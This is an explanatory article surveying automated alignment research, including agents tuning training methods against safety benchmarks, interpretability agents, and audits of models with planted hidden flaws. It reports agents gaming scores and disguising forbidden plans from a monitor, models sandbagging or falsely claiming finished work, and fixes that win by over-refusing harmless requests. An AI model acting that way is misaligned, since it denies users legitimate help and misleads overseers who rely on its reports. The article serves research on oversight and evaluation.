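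Even with several benchmarks, a higher benchmark score didn't always mean a safer model. The researchers used Petri to measure deception in models trained with four methods from different points on the leaderboard. Petri's scale runs from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5. The winning method scored 5.7, worse than the 5.4 of a method from the middle of the leaderboard, and a method from the bottom scored 8.1. Four methods are too few to establish a pattern, but the agents may have spent much of their effort on improvements that showed up only on the benchmarks.

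The fixes also made the models worse at following precise instructions. Scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following, but their tests were small and could miss drops of up to 11 to 13 points. Anthropic's announcement that the fixes did not degrade capabilities was too strong, because the check could rule out a collapse but not smaller losses.

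Refusing to help also tends to raise a model's safety score. In separate week-long runs, teams of twelve agents tried to fix ten problems at once in two larger models, using Petri to score the results. For the smaller of these models, the best acceptable method scored about 22, while another scored 48 but made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The researchers had expected this and added a check for it. Without that check, the method that scored 48 would have won and produced a less useful model, but the score would have shown only a large gain in safety.

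The trial closest to production used Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, as the target. The early version had received some of its alignment training, but not most of it. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on the researchers' measure, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result is much better than that of the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4. But the agent was trying to raise the Petri score in this trial, so Petri no longer provided an independent check, and the measure covers only ten failures.

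### Twenty-eight researchers and no experiments

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people for ideas. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, 2.5 years on average, and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

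The comparison favored the agents, because the 28 people could not run experiments. They submitted a written plan and never saw a score, while the agents could try an idea, see what went wrong and adjust it. The scoring rule made this a severe disadvantage, because a promising plan with one badly chosen setting could fail the capability check or leave one benchmark unimproved, and either would give it a zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

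The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150, which biases it upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and random error moved each score by about 3 points (one standard deviation), the highest score would still be about 8 points above the true value. The paper acknowledges both this bias and the lack of iteration, and says it does not treat the result as a direct comparison.

At a rate of 150 methods in 48 hours, the agents would have tried about 20 in the 6.4 hours it took them to overtake the best human idea, compared with about four human ideas per failure. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the agents' ideas were individually better. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were very similar. Both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differed only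 in whether a statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements rather than contradict everything.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. A similar chart in the paper compares the average of the agents' best ideas with the average human idea, which widens the difference.

A fairer test would give human researchers the same processors, the same leaderboard and 48 hours. They might well do much better, but they would also cost more than the agents. The study paid its human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors that trained the models. Even after all these corrections, there is a strong case that agents find a good fix more cheaply when a problem has a reliable score.

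### Human ideas as starting points

The 30 human ideas also served as starting points for 30 new runs. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction. The agents that started with a human idea had instructions to implement it faithfully, then improve it, and to abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The two groups reached similar scores.

The runs do not show that the agents could do without human ideas, because both groups had read the same survey of published research, nearly all of it presumably by people. Chen and colleagues point out that the runs compared only who set the direction. Whether a person or an agent did so made little difference.

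This seems to conflict with the earlier weak-to-strong experiment, in which assigned directions helped a great deal, possibly because the extra variety did not last here. In a further test on jailbreaks, a team of five agents given five different human ideas began with more variety than a team whose agents all had the same idea, but the difference was gone within about 20 methods. The directions in the weak-to-strong experiment were vague, so an agent could keep following one while changing its method, whereas a finished proposal is easier to try and drop. The tasks and models also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

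The agents' methods in the later experiment varied little. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach with a well-known precedent. For power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer one answer over another. Across the ten failures, broader exploration was not associated with better scores. On two failures, Chen and colleagues also tried rejecting any proposal that a language model judged too predictable. The resulting methods scored at least as well as the earlier ones, but on Petri the results were mixed, with the new method much safer for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

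Lack of variety may not matter much when a standard method works. A fix for sycophancy doesn't have to be new to be useful, so rediscovering a known method is harmless here, though it was a weakness in other systems. Variety would matter more for a failure that no published method can fix, and none of these runs tested that kind of failure.

### Cheating and a more cautious title

After each run, a monitor read everything the agents had done. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), which Chen and colleagues excluded. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" in its reasoning. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approved proposals. Only one cheating entry, a lucky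 resubmission, reached the top three of its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

These figures cover only the cheating that the monitor detected. The agents and the final reviewer of each suspicious case were both Claude Opus 4.8, so the reviewer might have missed cheating that the agents did not recognise as cheating. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that other agents might.

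People can read the records themselves, but the records are hard to interpret. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases from the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often formed a wrong or biased impression. The models sometimes cheated blatantly, and it was hard to predict when. When a task's metric was a poor match for the real question, they also often misunderstood the intent of the task.

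Chen and colleagues have since toned down their claims. In the original title, they claimed that automated researchers can "Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures". By November 2026 they had dropped "Reliably" and limited the claim to "Well-Characterized Alignment Failures", a qualification that was already in the last sentence of the original abstract. They also first wrote in the abstract that the methods preserved general capability. They now write that the methods largely preserve it, which is more accurate because the models had become worse at following instructions. The abstract now also describes the human researchers' methods as "one-shot methods", so readers can tell that the 28 people had no chance to revise their ideas.

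The current version also revises the reason given for choosing these problems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criterion of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. In reply, the first version said that work on these problems was comparatively safe to automate, because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The current version rightly rewords this. A benchmark applies the same rule to every method, but the rule can still be wrong. People had chosen these benchmarks and checked about 25 examples from each by hand, and for some of them a language model graded the answers.

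### What the agents did that older programs could not

The five working parts of a discovery system show where the agents have gone beyond the older programs and where they have not.

| Working part | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People chose the task, models, data and score, and suggested directions | People chose the failures, models and benchmarks, and agents usually chose the direction |
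| Generating | Agents | Agents, after other agents had surveyed the literature |
| Scoring | A program that people had set up | Programs that people had set up, some with a language model as judge |
| Judging novelty | Not part of the score | Not part of the score, except in two extra runs |
| Testing | People tried methods on mathematics, coding and a production model | People chose a hidden benchmark, larger models and Petri |

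The agents of 2026 differ most from earlier systems in how they generate ideas. BACON applied a few fixed rules to a table, and AM changed words in short LISP definitions without reasoning about what they meant. The 2026 agents could read a paper, write a complete training program based on it, and combine it with another agent's idea. The methods they produced also grew more complicated during a run without becoming useless, whereas AM's hit rate fell as its definitions got longer.

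The agents could also find out why something had failed. In EURISKO, a low Worth indicated that a weapon had done badly, but not why. Wen and colleagues give the example of a method that scores badly because its training becomes unstable. A search that keeps or discards ideas by their scores alone might abandon the whole approach. An agent can read the training log, find the instability, change a setting and try again.

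Wen and colleagues' agents also organised their own work, whereas AM repeated the same loop for every task. Agents given a fixed sequence, from proposing an idea through planning and coding to a full experiment, did worse than agents that chose their own steps. The latter often ran a small experiment first to check the assumption behind an idea, and went on to full training only if it held. These findings come from trial runs during development, not from a full-scale comparison.

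That finding complicates Langley's recommendation that people should influence a discovery system at all five steps he identified. Vague directions at the start helped the agents in the weak-to-strong experiment, but detailed instructions about how to work held them back. People seem to have contributed most before the search, when they designed the score, and after it, when they tested the results elsewhere.

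People's role in choosing the problem has changed much less. In Battleday and Gershman's terms, these were easy problems, because people had specified the inputs, the outputs and the measure of error. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are much less neat. BACON's developers gave it two columns of data that were both relevant. The agents had a far larger search space, but someone had already turned their problem into numbers too.

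### More problems with scores

If agents do well wherever there is a score, researchers could create more scores. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues for a large benchmark of safety research tasks. AI companies already use benchmarks to speed up work on capabilities, but the existing ones for safety research are small and cover only parts of the field. A large one could show which tasks people can safely delegate, and to which models. It would also give AI companies something worthwhile to compete on.

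A numerical score might help detect sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse than it could. According to frmsaul, OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra doing this on safety research tasks. A low score could also mean that the model is bad at the work, so someone would still have to investigate.

frmsaul accepts that people would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising and why. Some problems are also hard to turn into a score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on more capable models. The hope is that automating the rest would give researchers more time for these. Safety research can also make models more capable, but frmsaul expects that effect to be small next to the effort already going into capabilities.

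The two experiments support much of this argument, since agents quickly and cheaply made progress on problems that had taken up researchers' time. They give less support to the claim that anyone can easily verify the results of such tasks, even when the AI doing them is untrusted. Anyone could verify that the agents' scores had gone up, but finding out why required new datasets, larger models and a monitor to read their work.

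They also suggest that the benchmark would need several different tests for each problem, because methods developed on one test often failed on the others. It would also need some tests that no agent or company had seen. A popular public leaderboard would make those hard to maintain, because each time companies used the hidden tests to choose between models, the tests would become a little more like practice material, and someone would have to write new ones.

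## AI agents in interpretability research

Interpretability is the part of alignment research most like the sciences DENDRAL and Adam were built for, though its experiments are far quicker. A researcher can change one part of a neural network, rerun it on the same sentence and measure exactly how the output differs, thousands of times a day. But people rarely know how a network performs a task, so they often have nothing to check an agent's explanation against.

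Programs can now describe what a single part of a neural network responds to, find the parts behind a particular behaviour, and form and test hypotheses about what those parts do. In each case people first decided what would count as a part. That choice determines which explanations are short enough to find, as the choice of LISP did for AM.

### Describing what a neuron responds to

A neuron in a language model produces a number, its activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, in three steps:

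1. GPT-4 read some text with the neuron's activation marked beside each token, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. A language model that saw only this explanation predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other text.
3. The score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated.

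Suppose a neuron's activations on "The war began in 1914" are 0, 2, 0, 0 and 8. The explanation "years" might lead to the predictions 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, which have a correlation of 0.97 with the real values. The explanation "war" might lead to 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0, which have a correlation of 0.

People don't have to read the explanations to score them, so the method works on a huge scale. OpenAI released explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2, and called the explanations imperfect. Few of them were good. Cammarata recalled in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The research group EleutherAI later estimated that describing 1.5 million parts of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

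Explanations with high scores can still be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) put GPT-4's explanations through two stricter tests. The first checked whether a neuron responded to every text that mentioned the concept in its explanation and to no others. The second checked whether changing the neuron's activation changed the model's behavior. For example, if a neuron carries information about years, replacing its activation with its activation on a sentence about a different year should change what the model does with the year. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates on the first test, and changing the neurons they described had little or no effect on the second.

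The first failure does more damage to the explanations. If all the years in the test text come from the twentieth century, the explanations "years" and "twentieth-century years" predict the same activations and get the same score. BACON's three invented planets had the same fault, since two different formulas fitted them.

A description can be correct even if it fails the intervention test. A neuron can respond to something without affecting the model's output, just as a dashboard warning light responds to low oil without affecting the engine. Several neurons may also carry the same information, so changing one makes little difference. But suppressing a "lying" neuron will stop a model from lying only if the neuron is a cause of the lies, and a correlation can't establish that.

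### Neurons or features

Bills and colleagues' low success rate might have meant that GPT-4 was bad at describing neurons, or that neurons were the wrong things to describe. Many researchers suspected the latter. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If so, most neurons have no short, accurate description, and using a better model to describe them wouldn't help.

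Researchers therefore began to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few "features" from a long list. A feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons that ideally stands for one concept. A language model can then describe the features much as it would describe neurons. People choose the length of the list and how the autoencoder balances accuracy against using few features, so the features are partly a product of those choices.

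Features also leave out some of a model's activity. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the loss by considering what happens when an autoencoder's version of the activity replaces the original at one point in a model. In this informal extrapolation about the autoencoders of the time, the model usually gets as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Someone could therefore have had a perfect description of every feature and still missed much of what the model was doing.

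Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has come to think that neurons were the right units. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Faults in the tools made some functions appear unrelated. For example, one neuron responded to the Titanic but also to seemingly unrelated text. It was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool had missed because it analyzed only earlier words.

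These percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata admits. A result from an older image model is more persuasive. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret at first, but 99 to 100% were after some changes to the architecture, with the same training data and no increase in size. If a shortage of neurons had made them hard to interpret, they should have stayed that way.

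In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to pick out relevant neurons in open models. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

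If Cammarata is right, researchers spent several years and a lot of computing power describing units that they didn't need. They could not have seen this clearly from the automated scores, because a neuron can score low either because it responds to a jumble of things or because the describer is poor. The new descriptions, if researchers have checked them only on ordinary text, may also not hold in situations unlike anything in the training data. Anticipating bad behaviour in those situations was one of the field's original aims, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

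### Finding the circuit behind a behaviour

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a model that together produce a particular behaviour, such as the language model GPT-2 Small continuing the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number greater than 17. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe how researchers look for such circuits and present ACDC, a program that automates one stage of the work.

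People do the earlier stages. They choose the behaviour, write prompts that produce it and decide how to measure it. They also choose the units, which might be single neurons or larger components such as attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's. They then write a "corrupted" version of each prompt that lacks the crucial information. For example, if the prompt asks for the year a war ended, they can change the start year to 1501, because almost any end year is then possible.

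ACDC begins with every connection between the units and works backwards from the output:

1. It takes one connection and replaces the signal on it with the signal from the corrupted prompt.
2. It measures how far the network's predictions have moved from the original ones.
3. If the change makes the predictions worse by less than a threshold that people have set, it removes the connection for good. Otherwise it puts the connection back.
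4. It goes on to the next connection.

The measure in step 2 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

`D = Σ p log(p / q)`

For each possible next token, p is the probability the original network assigns and q is the probability the reduced network assigns. D is 0 when the two networks make identical predictions. With a threshold of 0.01, ACDC would discard a connection if removing it raised D from 0.100 to 0.104, and keep it if removing it raised D from 0.104 to 0.150.

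On the war-dates task, ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 connections. People had already found all 68 by hand, and these connections included all five types of component in the published circuit.

### Three ways to check a circuit

That test measured whether ACDC could rediscover published circuits. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that those circuits probably include some unnecessary connections and omit some important ones, so ACDC's result may be correct even where it differs from them.

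Networks built to carry out a known algorithm provide a more reliable answer to check against. Conmy and colleagues used two tiny ones, one that reverses a list and one that calculates what fraction of a list consists of the letter x. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced signals with zeros, but did poorly on both when it replaced them with signals from corrupted inputs. On real language models, the researchers still preferred corrupted inputs, because zeros can push a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. When the circuit is unknown, nobody can choose between the two settings by comparing their results with the correct answer.

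A third check is to look for circuits where there shouldn't be any. The researchers reset the weights of a trained network, which destroyed the ability under study, and ran ACDC and two other methods on it. The other two could still improve their scores to some extent on the reset network, which suggests they are somewhat prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

The choice of score can also cause ACDC to miss real parts of a circuit. Some attention heads make the correct answer less likely. If the score measures only how strongly the model prefers that answer, removing these heads improves the score, so ACDC discards them. Divergence from the original model's predictions is a better measure, but even then ACDC found the opposing heads only with very small thresholds.

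*MechRL* (2026) makes the search reusable by using reinforcement learning to train an agent to remove connections. The reward is based on interventions like ACDC's. One trained agent found circuits for twelve behaviours, and then for others it had not trained on, without a new search for each. The method still assumes that the chosen connections are the right units. If a mechanism is spread thinly over many heads, or one head does several jobs, a search over heads will return a set of heads that reproduces the behaviour but doesn't explain it.

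### Letting an agent form hypotheses

A circuit is only a wiring diagram, and someone still has to work out what each part does. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave this job to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. People chose the behaviour and supplied 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's parts. For each part, the agent repeated three steps:

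1. It examined the results of its previous experiments.
2. It wrote down three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
3. It chose new experiments and gave its reasons.

The agent could see which words an attention head drew on, read the model's provisional prediction at any layer, or replace a head's output with its output on a different prompt. It could also write its own prompts. In one behaviour studied, the model completed the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find out whether a head dealt only with giving, the agent tried "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls for each part.

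Claude then grouped parts that seemed to do the same job. Haklay and colleagues took six circuits that people had already explained, each with 8 to 64 attention heads, and had GPT-5 match the agent's explanations to the published ones. The agent did fairly well, though its explanations usually didn't agree perfectly with the published ones.

A much simpler system, in which Claude read a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanations in one go, did the same. This is surprising because choosing experiments is supposed to be what makes an agent useful. Haklay and colleagues think the agent's experiments were an advantage, but one that comparing only the final answers doesn't measure. Alternatively, the experiments may have added little because these circuits were already so well known.

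### Memorised answers and a faulty key

Claude already knew at least one of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the "Mary and John" circuit without letting it run anything, it listed individual attention heads by number and said what they did. This would have been easy to miss during the experiments, because Claude never said it recognised the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and still made mistakes. For another circuit, it hadn't obviously memorised the paper, but it could guess an algorithm similar to the published one from the task alone.

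To test whether Claude was relying on memory, the researchers mixed each real result with a shuffled version of itself, in proportions from all real to all shuffled. An agent reciting a paper would be equally accurate at every proportion. Claude's accuracy barely changed until the shuffled part passed 70% and then fell sharply, so memory can't fully explain its accuracy. At lower proportions, Claude may have remembered the answer, or the mixed data may have kept enough of the real pattern for Claude to find it.

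The published explanations were not always right either. An earlier paper had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small model, a "previous-token head", one that attends to the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this label. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 pieces of ordinary text, the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent graded against labels like this could lose marks for a more accurate answer. Chemists could settle a dispute over one of DENDRAL's isomers by checking whether the structure was legal, but there is no such rule for a label like "previous-token head", and people can reasonably disagree about whether 42% is enough.

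### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also tried a score that doesn't require a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's predictions. The size of the change in predictions therefore works as a distance between the heads, and a good grouping should put heads with a small distance between them in the same group.

For each head, a is the average distance to the other heads in its group and b is the average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score, called a silhouette, is:

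`s = (b − a) / max(a, b)`

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.4, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives averages over all the heads in a circuit.

| Behaviour | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
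| Completing acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Naming an object's colour | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Tracking which box holds what | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent scored well above chance on all five circuits, but on average it did worse than people on each. Its best run beat the published grouping on three of them. Because the test needs no answer key, a researcher could take advantage of this by running the agent many times and keeping the most coherent result. However, comparing the best of several attempts with a single published grouping makes the agent's results in the last column look better.

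The swap test scores only how an agent groups the attention heads, so an agent that sorts them correctly could describe every group wrongly without losing points. The test also doesn't check whether heads are the right units, because it can only swap parts that people have chosen.

### Agents that look for planted flaws

An agent can help determine whether a model is safe by looking for harmful behaviour that the model conceals, rather than explaining harmless behaviour that is already visible. Researchers test such agents on models in which they have planted flaws, so they can check whether the agents find them.

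In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Each version had one of 14 flaws, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and inventing citations. The researchers trained some versions on chats in which an assistant displayed the flaw, and others on 40,000 fictional documents that described it. The models often revealed their flaws when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using two methods of different strength.

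The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then named ten possible flaws. It succeeded if a language model judged any of the ten correct. Each version of the agent investigated every model 16 times, or 896 investigations in all.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with many openings written by a helper model | 58.0% |
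| The model's guesses at what a user would say, with prompts from a helper | 53.2% |
| Replies whose first words a helper had written | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The same tricks without the helper model did no better than ordinary chat, so the improvement seems to have come from the variety of prompts. Petri, the tool that Chen and colleagues used to test their trained models, lowered the agent's overall success rate but helped it find particular flaws. With Petri's summaries, the agent found models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 without them. For a flaw concerning animal welfare, the agent's successes fell from 60 without the summaries to 37 with them.

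Tools that look inside the model were disappointing. On the easiest group of models, which had learned their flaws from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned their flaws from chats. Some tools produced good clues when the researchers tested them alone but didn't improve the automated audit, because the agent didn't use them enough, couldn't separate the clues from noise, or failed to turn them into a hypothesis.

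### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the flaw. The best tool found over 80% of the flaws in models trained on documents. For models trained on chats, it brought only a modest improvement, which mostly disappeared when the models were trained more strongly not to admit the flaw. A model trained on documents has read thousands of descriptions of its own flaw, so it already contains a description for the tool to find. A flaw that arises by accident, for example because training rewarded answers that people liked, has probably never been described to the model. The results for chat-trained models are therefore likely to be the better guide to accidental flaws, though chats written to display one flaw are also artificial.

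A planted flaw is also easier to find because it comes from brief training on one theme, and an investigator may be able to compare the model before and after that training. Shone and Dunlap did this neuron by neuron to help an auditor find hidden behaviours. With a natural flaw, there may be no clean earlier version to compare. The AuditBench agent was also told that there was one flaw to find, and its nine wrong guesses carried no penalty. In a real audit, the model might have several flaws or none, and someone would have to investigate each wrong guess.

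However, the AuditBench models were specially trained not to confess, while many natural flaws show up in ordinary use because nothing has hidden them. So 58% could be too low for obvious natural flaws and far too high for subtle ones.

### Turning activity into text

A newer method avoids the choice between neurons, features and heads. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn a list of activations into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains them together, with higher rewards for closer reconstructions.

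This method resembles that of Bills and colleagues, in which one model describes and another predicts, but it covers a whole pattern of activity, and the describer improves with training. Its descriptions became more informative over time about things like a user's occupation. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they checked these cases with other methods. Agents that used the descriptions also did better than agents without them at investigating a model with a planted flaw, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

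Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true. If the second model ignores a false detail, the reconstruction is just as close and the reward is no lower. Readers may also trust the descriptions more than a list of features because they are in fluent English. The independent checks are therefore important, and they take up researchers' time.

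Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless moved towards methods of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but that a complete account had proved difficult. Over the past year the team has turned to work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

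Lindsey says that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and that tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs on models in use. The team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. For now, people mostly monitor models by reading their outputs and written reasoning, but this is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

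## Alignment questions that no score settles

In the agent experiments of 2026, people could check at least part of each result, for example against a benchmark, a published circuit or a flaw they had planted. The companies' plan also depends on questions whose answers nobody can check this way. The most important is whether a new model, more capable than any before it, is safe to use. Agents can already write a great deal about that question, but it is hard to know whether they are right.

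### Which fields suit automated discovery

In 1983, after his work on AM and EURISKO, Lenat listed the conditions that he thought make a field suitable for automated discovery:

- People have explored the field as little as possible, because a program does best on new ground.
- The program can run experiments or simulate them. Exobiology, the study of life beyond Earth, is almost entirely unexplored but fails this condition.
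- There are too many candidates for a person to search by hand, but not too many for heuristics. When EURISKO designed electronic devices, about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. At one in a billion the search would have been hopeless, and at one in five nobody would have needed the program.
- The field contains many kinds of objects and operations, related in many ways.
- It has many good heuristics but no algorithm that simply solves the problem.
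- There are ways to generate candidates, to discard bad ones early and to evaluate the rest.
- The language in which the program writes its candidates suits them.

He added that a field too new to have human experts would also suit a program that looks for heuristics, since any useful heuristic would be welcome.

Lenat admitted that it was circular to use these conditions to explain AM and EURISKO. EURISKO did best in the war game and in chip design, the two fields that fitted the conditions most closely, but that is to be expected when the conditions were drawn up afterwards. Lenat thought that only further research, in both new and old fields, could test them.

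Alignment is a new field in this sense, though Lenat never discussed it. The table compares three alignment tasks with five of his conditions. The entries are informal judgements and do not come from Lenat or any of the experiments.

| Condition | Lowering a deception benchmark | Explaining a circuit | Judging whether a more capable model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little explored | Partly, since many methods are in print | Mostly, since people have explained only a few circuits | Yes |
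| Experiments | Yes, train for half an hour and score the result | Yes, change a part and rerun the model | Only on stand-ins, such as weaker models and staged tests |
| Size of the search | Suitable, since agents found good methods within about 200 attempts | Suitable for finding connections, unclear for explanations | Unknown |
| Generate, discard, evaluate | All three | The first two, and some evaluation | Generate, and discard obvious mistakes |
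| Suitable language | Yes, training code | In dispute (neurons, features or attention heads) | No agreed terms for what makes a model safe |

All three tasks involve many kinds of objects and plenty of rules of thumb, so the two remaining conditions don't separate them.

The entries for the first two tasks roughly match what happened. Agents did well on the deception benchmarks and only fairly well at explaining circuits. This only weakly supports the list, because anyone filling in the table now already knows the results.

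Judging whether a more capable model is safe looks most like exobiology. The field is largely unexplored, which would normally favour automated discovery, but the decisive experiment is to give the model real power and see what it does, which could be dangerous. The field also lacks experts. A program might well produce useful heuristics for judging safety, but someone would still have to recognise which were useful.

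### How an assessment can be convincing and wrong

Lenat's list omits the consequences of a mistake. When EURISKO designed a bad fleet, it lost a simulated battle and tried another design. A mistake about the safety of a very capable model could be much harder to undo. This difference is central to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published in May 2026.

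In one hypothetical scenario, a company uses each generation of agents to help align the next. At every step, people and agents produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate, based on all the available evidence, of the probability that the new model is safe in a stated sense. Here, "safe" means not scheming, where scheming is secretly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the probability is high enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor.

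Bowkis and colleagues ask what could go wrong with automated alignment research when the agents aren't scheming and the research seems to have succeeded. They set aside two other failures. The agents might sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next model, in which case people would at least know they had failed.

Their argument starts from the fact that researchers can't measure what they care about. They can't give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm to see whether it takes it, so they have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of internal activity. They then have to judge how much these reveal about the new model in real use. Chen and colleagues accept that their own benchmarks have this limitation. They add that they didn't test whether their improvements would survive a lot of further training on other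 tasks.

Deciding how much a proxy reveals is a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. Some fuzzy tasks are easier to supervise, such as judging whether a photograph shows a bus. Few people could write down a complete rule for this, but they rarely get it wrong. As an example of systematically flawed judgement, Bowkis and colleagues cite nineteenth-century physicists' widespread belief in the aether, a supposed medium for light, despite little evidence for it. Hard-to-supervise judgements also come up in work that looks mechanical. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret an ambiguous conversation.

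The next step in the argument is that reviewers will miss many of the resulting errors. Agents trained to produce research that human judges approve of will learn to avoid the mistakes that judges catch, leaving the ones that judges overlook. Agents also make errors that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, revealing the test's purpose to the model. Agents can write more than people have time to read, and they may one day use arguments that people can't follow. If they also design the metrics, a flaw in one metric will affect every study that relies on it.

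This part of the case rests more on reasoning than measurement. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. But people caught those errors, so the figures don't show how many errors go unnoticed. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and checking their agents' methods took them far less time than coming up with the methods themselves would have. They expect this to change if people reward agents only for results, and suggest also training agents to produce work that people can follow.

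People might also learn to distrust research by AI. If a thousand AI-written studies changed their minds only as much as ten good human ones, the company would waste a lot of computing power but wouldn't become overconfident. This seems likely while people keep finding errors. Distrust is less of a safeguard once wrong results look as good as right ones, because people then have to guess how much to discount AI research.

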